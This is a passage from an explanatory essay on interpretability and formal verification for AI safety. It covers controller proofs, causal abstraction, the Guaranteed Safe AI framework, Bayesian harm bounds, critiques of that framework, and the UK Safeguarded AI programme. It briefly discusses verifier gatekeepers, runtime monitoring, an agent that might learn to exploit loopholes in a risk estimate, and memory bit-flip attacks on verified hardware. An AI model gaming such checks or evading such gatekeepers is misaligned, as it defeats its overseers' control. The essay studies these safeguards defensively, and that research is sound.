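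If a model is hard to understand mainly because of what it has learned, changing its form won't remove the difficulty. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) argues that what a model has learned is probably the main source of difficulty, and that matrix operations are the easiest to understand of all the known ways to build general intelligence. The values in a matrix are at least easy to read, whereas measuring the strength of a single connection in hardware modelled on neurons could be a huge task.

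Forcing most of a network's connections to zero can make it easier to read, but *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimates that enough sparsity to help makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Less sparsity leaves the network almost as messy as before. These figures depend on the training method. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* warns against dismissing all interpretability research because of a supposed conflict between quality and interpretability, and recommends judging each claim separately.

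### What a proof needs from the names

The proofs about the shutdown controller don't depend on what its variables are called. If we renamed "fault" to x₃ and the pressure, temperature and vibration sensors to x₇, x₁₂ and x₃₁, a proof checker would still accept every step. The controller would still shut down exactly when x₇ is 1 and at least one of x₁₂ and x₃₁ is 1. It would still be monotone, and the probability that it keeps running when x₃ is true would still be 17.2%.

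The names are essential for concluding from the proof that the controller misses 17.2% of real faults. If an electrician swaps the cables of the pressure and vibration sensors, the controller stops the machine only when the vibration sensor and at least one other sensor fire. During a fault, this happens with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.588, so the controller now misses 41.2% of faults, even though the theorem about x₃ and x₇ is still true.

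Some guarantees are less sensitive to such mistakes. With the shield that orders a shutdown whenever two sensors fire, the controller treats all three sensors alike, so swapping cables changes nothing. But if the electrician reverses the pressure signal, so that 1 means "silent", both versions fail:

| Controller | Wiring | Missed faults | Needless shutdowns without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 17.2% | 4.4% |
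| Original | Pressure and vibration swapped | 41.2% | 8.4% |
| Original | Pressure signal reversed | 90.8% | 39.6% |
| With shield | Correct | 12.4% | 9.8% |
| With shield | Pressure and vibration swapped | 12.4% | 9.8% |
| With shield | Pressure signal reversed | 47.6% | 40.2% |

An engineer can look for these errors by comparing the model with the plant. According to the probability tables, 18% of readings from the pressure input should be 1. The figure would be 33% if the cables were swapped and 82% if the signal were reversed, so a hundred independent readings would usually reveal the problem. Wentworth has this kind of outside check in mind, and its result is statistical even when the proof about the model is rigorous.

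Only the variables that appear in a property need correct names. The ACAS Xu properties involve only inputs and outputs, whose meaning is clear, so nobody has to know what any of the 300 hidden units represents. For properties like these, a Bayesian network's labels give it no advantage.

A Bayesian network lets engineers state properties about variables that no sensor measures, such as the probability that a machine keeps running given a fault. A neural network that only maps readings to decisions has no fault variable, so an engineer would have to supply a separate model of faults. However, someone must also check that the variable labelled "fault" corresponds to real faults, which may require opening the machine.

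### Readable and provable are different

People can understand a model without being able to prove what it will do. For example, every node of a Bayesian network can have a clear name and a small table while the treewidth is too high for exact inference. Conversely, researchers have used verifiers to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, although nobody can interpret the networks' weights.

A program can check a proof without anyone understanding the model, though human understanding can help researchers find a short proof, as it did for the small transformers that return the largest of four numbers. The Alignment Research Center, which works on estimating a network's behaviour, expects the structure of most neural networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. It therefore imagines an explanation in a formal language, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network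 itself, which an algorithm would use to compute the estimate.

Readability still matters for deciding what to prove. The diagram made it easy to see that the controller depended on the pressure sensor. A verifier would have found this dependence only if someone had thought to check for it. With a network of millions of weights, engineers have to work out what to check without the help of a readable diagram.

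### Testing what a hidden unit represents

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that some models are easier to interpret because people can change a node and see what happens. Another replied that this also works for neural networks, though in a transformer the right thing to change seems to be a pattern across many units rather than a single unit. Geiger, Icard and Potts, whose work Xuan recommends to AI safety researchers, have developed this idea in papers since 2020 using causal abstraction. A small causal model with named variables is an abstraction of a network if, under some translation between the two, matching interventions have matching effects.

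The controller can again serve as an example. Let p, t and v be the three readings, and suppose a network computes

$$u=\max(0,\,t+v)-\max(0,\,t+v-1)$$

and shuts the machine down when p + u ≥ 2. An analyst suspects that u represents "temperature or vibration is firing". To test this, the analyst runs the network on a reading where only pressure fires, but replaces u with its value from a reading where only vibration fires. The value of u changes from 0 to 1, and the network switches from "keep running" to "shut down", as the hypothesis predicts. There are eight possible readings for each of the two runs, so checking all 64 combinations proves the hypothesis. In a large network, analysts can usually test only a sample, and the result is evidence rather than proof.

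Observing the network without changing anything could mislead us about which quantities affect its decision. Suppose another quantity w always equals u, but later layers don't use w. Both would seem to represent the same thing, but replacing w never changes the decision, so the decision doesn't depend on w.

The test becomes less informative as the translation becomes more complex. With no limit on complexity, an analyst could use a lookup table that lists, for every combination of runs, an internal state that happens to produce the predicted decision. Almost any hypothesis that fits the network's ordinary decisions would then pass. Analysts can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, such as single units or weighted sums of units. But a failed test may then mean only that the network represents the variable in a more complicated way.

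Even a proved abstraction links u only to the network's inputs, not to the plant. If the temperature cable is loose, the machine can overheat while u still correctly represents "temperature or vibration is firing" for the signals that reach the network.

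## From a proof about a model to a claim about safety

A proof about a controller doesn't show that the machine it controls is safe. For that, an engineer also needs a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings, and a reason to believe that this description is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around this step from a proof to a claim about safety.

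### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as having three components besides the AI itself. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

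The shield that keeps a car from hitting an obstacle is a small example. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, and its specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle. Its verifier checks ten times a second that the network's proposed action keeps the car in the safe set. Nobody has to understand the network, because only actions that pass this check take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, and hand control to a trusted backup if any appear.

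They grade the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully. These are the world models:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
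| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Black-box simulators rank low because nobody can inspect their assumptions, and because learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Experts can examine a causal model arrow by arrow and say where it stops applying, although they still have to check that its labels match real things.

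Another reason to prefer causal models is that the world model has to predict the effects of the AI's actions, which are interventions. A simulator trained on the earlier plant's records of load and harm could reproduce them perfectly and still overstate the harm from always reducing the load, because the operators reduced it mostly when faults were severe.

We can't infer from the ranking which option is most likely to succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty for models made of readable programs, and doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. An inaccurate causal model at level 3 could well be a worse guide than a good simulator at level 1.

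Level 5 is less impressive than its position suggests. The rule "if two sensors fire, shut down" holds in every possible world because it mentions only readings and decisions. The proofs about ACAS Xu's advisories also hold in every possible world, but because they too cover only readings and decisions, they don't show that two aircraft stay apart.

The specifications have eight levels:

| Level | Safety specification |
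|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

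Most of the properties in earlier sections are at level 3. The rule about stop signs that relied on a second trained network is at level 4. The higher levels matter because a powerful system can exploit the difference between harm and a measurable stand-in for it. A rule that works in ordinary situations may fail once a system searches for the best way to satisfy it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 3 are forms of testing, and levels 4 and 5 are automated searches for failures. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8 the verifier also measures how much it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can include a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and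 colleagues want level 8 or higher, and think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people only need to trust the small program that checks the proofs.

### How errors in the world model enter

Suppose that for any event, the modelled and the real probability differ by at most δ. Then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm})\le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm})+\delta$$

If someone proves that the modelled probability of harm is at most one in a million, and δ is 1%, the real probability is at most 1.0001%. Proving that the modelled probability is zero would lower this bound by only 0.0001 percentage points. The remaining 1% comes from the world model, so no verifier can reduce it.

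Modelling errors can matter most for rare events, because an error of a few percentage points can be many times larger than the probability the model gives. Suppose six sensors each miss a tenth of all faults, and the model treats them as independent. It then gives a probability of one in a million that all six miss the same fault. If they share a power supply that is dead 5% of the time, the real probability is about 5%, or 50,000 times higher. With the same omission, the shutdown controller's real rate of missed faults, which are much more common, was only about four percentage points higher than the model's.

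A limit on the relative error would be more useful. If the model never understated a probability by more than a factor of ten, a proved probability of one in a million would mean a true probability of at most one in 100,000. But if the model leaves out even one common cause of failure, such as a shared power supply, it can understate the probability by more than any such factor.

Testing can't easily establish a small δ either. Estimating the probability of one event to within one in a million, with 95% confidence, can take about 1.8 trillion independent observations. Bounding the harm directly takes far fewer trials, but if engineers could run those trials, they wouldn't need the proof.

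Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this lower bound is only 60% over the 50 decisions of the car that must keep its distance. For a controller that acts ten times a second, keeping the total probability of error over one hour below one in a million requires an ε of about 3 in 100 billion.

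So engineers have to keep δ small mostly by choosing the right problem. They can pick a setting that people built and control, where the relevant physics is well tested. They can shorten the period that a guarantee covers and verify the system again before each extension. They can also replace a single prediction with a set of possibilities. For example, a shield that allows for wet roads also covers dry ones, and δ becomes the probability that the road is more slippery than a wet one. On ice, the car might slow at only 1 metre per second squared and need 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, three times as far as the shield allows for. If the car meets such ice on one trip in 10,000, δ is 0.0001 per trip.

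### Bounding harm over many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the idea of a set to whole theories of the world. Several theories fit the data and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their estimates of the probability of harm can be far too low if the right theory is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right theory's, but it may be far too cautious.

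Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method leaves out the implausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far. It then keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let τ* be the true theory and P(τ*) its probability before any data. If α < r · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − r, the following holds at every point in time:

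$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\text{ kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

Suppose there are three theories, equally likely at the start, and an AI proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

For 90% confidence, α has to be just under 3.3%, which excludes theory C and gives a bound on harm of 1%. For 95% confidence, α has to be just under 1.7%, so C is included and the bound rises to 60%. We could therefore permit or block the action on the same evidence, depending on how much confidence we require.

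The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero, that the posteriors are exact, and that each theory treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't. The data don't have to be independent. If they are independent and come from a fixed distribution, a simpler bound eventually holds, which is the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. But the theorem gives no figure for how much data this takes.

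Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game with ten actions and 1,024 theories. Higher rewards are better, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion.

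Computation is the larger obstacle, because exact posteriors generally can't be computed in practice, and finding the set of theories to keep is harder still. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, including the danger that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. With an estimated posterior, the theorem guarantees the bound only if the estimation error is also bounded, and bounding it brings back the problem of verifying a large network.

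### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the whole approach in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

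Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a body for years, and before anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer misinforms nobody, they would first have to know who will read it.

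One reply is that useful guarantees can be much narrower. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, writes in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) that a DNA synthesis machine could be limited to a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. Proving that the machine makes nothing else requires no model of the human body. This seems a good answer for known sequences, but it leaves the biological judgments to the board and doesn't help with a new sequence that might be either a medicine or a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a bound, and Dickson's objection does apply to that proposal.

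Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. Predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less informative than predicting 43.7, but it is much easier to get right. If the model's possibilities include everything that can really happen, a proof that covers all of them also covers reality. This also helps answer Dickson's related objection that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A conservative model can start from a range of conditions instead, as the tools for verifying neural controllers do, but the proof can fail if the range is too wide.

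The dispute is therefore over whether a model can be conservative enough to be right and still specific enough to be useful. One commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that this is feasible for safety properties that matter. Another asks how anyone would build such a model of human psychology to prove that an AI doesn't manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues' game gives the sceptics some support, because caution made the guardrail nearly useless even in a world with 1,024 theories. But a real machine can be an easier case than their game if its designers build it with wide safety margins.

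Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one that works. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

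Both sides expect AI to help with proofs, but they disagree about modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models to write world models as readable programs, suggest specifications and search for proofs. Dickson saw little evidence that AI would help with modelling, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. So far the clearest gains have come in proofs.

### Hardware and adversaries

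The machine in use may differ from the one described in a proof. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesiser has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect that the proof leaves out. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because a user can't tell which system is answering. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

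Attackers can also break the assumptions of a correct proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One technique is to read the same rows of a memory chip repeatedly until bits in neighbouring rows flip, which no ordinary model of a program allows for. They propose building up from simple components, such as sensors and memory, whose proofs include their physics and which erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them.

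That would narrow the gap, but each component's proof again assumes a limited kind of attacker. Outsiders need a way to trust that a proof belongs to the system in front of them, which Ammann later listed as an open problem in the revised plan for *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a British research programme. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware may help, but researchers still have to adapt them to this purpose.

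### Narrow guarantees and general systems

Ammann presents the framework as worth serious investment, but not as a complete solution. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, she compares it to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state a tiny probability of collapse for a given load. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber expects similar estimates for AI in particular areas, such as planning the operation of a power grid.

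The comparison is apt, but it also supports Dickson. Bridge engineers calculate tolerances and failure rates, and Dickson doesn't object to using formal models to produce estimates, only to calling those estimates guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and welcomes formal verification as part of a portfolio but objects that many papers claim too much for it.

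A commenter on Ammann's post objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but about general AI when they explain why guarantees are needed. This is a fair complaint about some of the advocacy. A verified power-grid controller is worth having, but it doesn't constrain a general-purpose model that someone else runs without a verifier. To reduce the risk from such models, governments and companies would have to agree to use powerful AI only with a verifier.

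The same commenter argues, less convincingly, that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can detect signs that the world model has failed.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources above is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run systems such as energy grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. The hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

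The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The money went to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser.

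Her revised plan of May 2026 gives two reasons: AI has advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also says that its original hypothesis, that high-risk AI might not become openly available, has proved false. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI rather than route powerful AI through a gatekeeper.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then attack the software. ARIA has not yet announced the teams it selected in the first round. The programme ends in late 2027.

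ARIA doesn't say that physical systems proved too hard to model, and its existing projects on them continued to their planned end, including one that is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. But δ is also easiest to keep small in software, because people designed the processor and the operating system and can describe both almost exactly. The change moves the programme closer to what Dickson thought formal verification could do, and further from guarantees about the open world.

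### World models for safety engineers

Researchers at the University of York approach the problem from safety engineering, where developers have to justify confidence in a system before and during its use. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that the world models now popular in AI research are built to predict and usually leave out the assumptions and limits that a safety argument depends on. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car when visibility deteriorates or a sensor becomes less reliable.

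*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes world models based on structural causal models. These world models combine causal links, probabilities and explicit rules about the conditions under which a system can operate safely. An engineer could use the same model to trace hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in use. If experts audited it fully, it would be a level 3 world model on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. The paper's examples cover hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements for automated driving. They are a step towards a probabilistic guarantee but don't yet provide one.

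### What regulators accept

Aviation has gone furthest in accepting proofs as evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which American and European regulators recognise. The supplement allows a manufacturer to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided the method is sound and the manufacturer justifies every assumption. Tests on the actual hardware are still necessary, because a proof about the code doesn't show how the processor will behave.

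These rules suit ordinary programs, in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the weights of a neural network. Even the ACAS Xu specification for real aircraft uses large numerical tables, and its neural networks came from a research project to compress those tables.

For road vehicles, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four risk levels, but doesn't require it. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles rely on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation, together with tests on tracks and public roads. A manufacturer can include a proof in that documentation. The authorities would have to judge the proof's world model like any other engineering assumption, and the car would still have to pass the tests.
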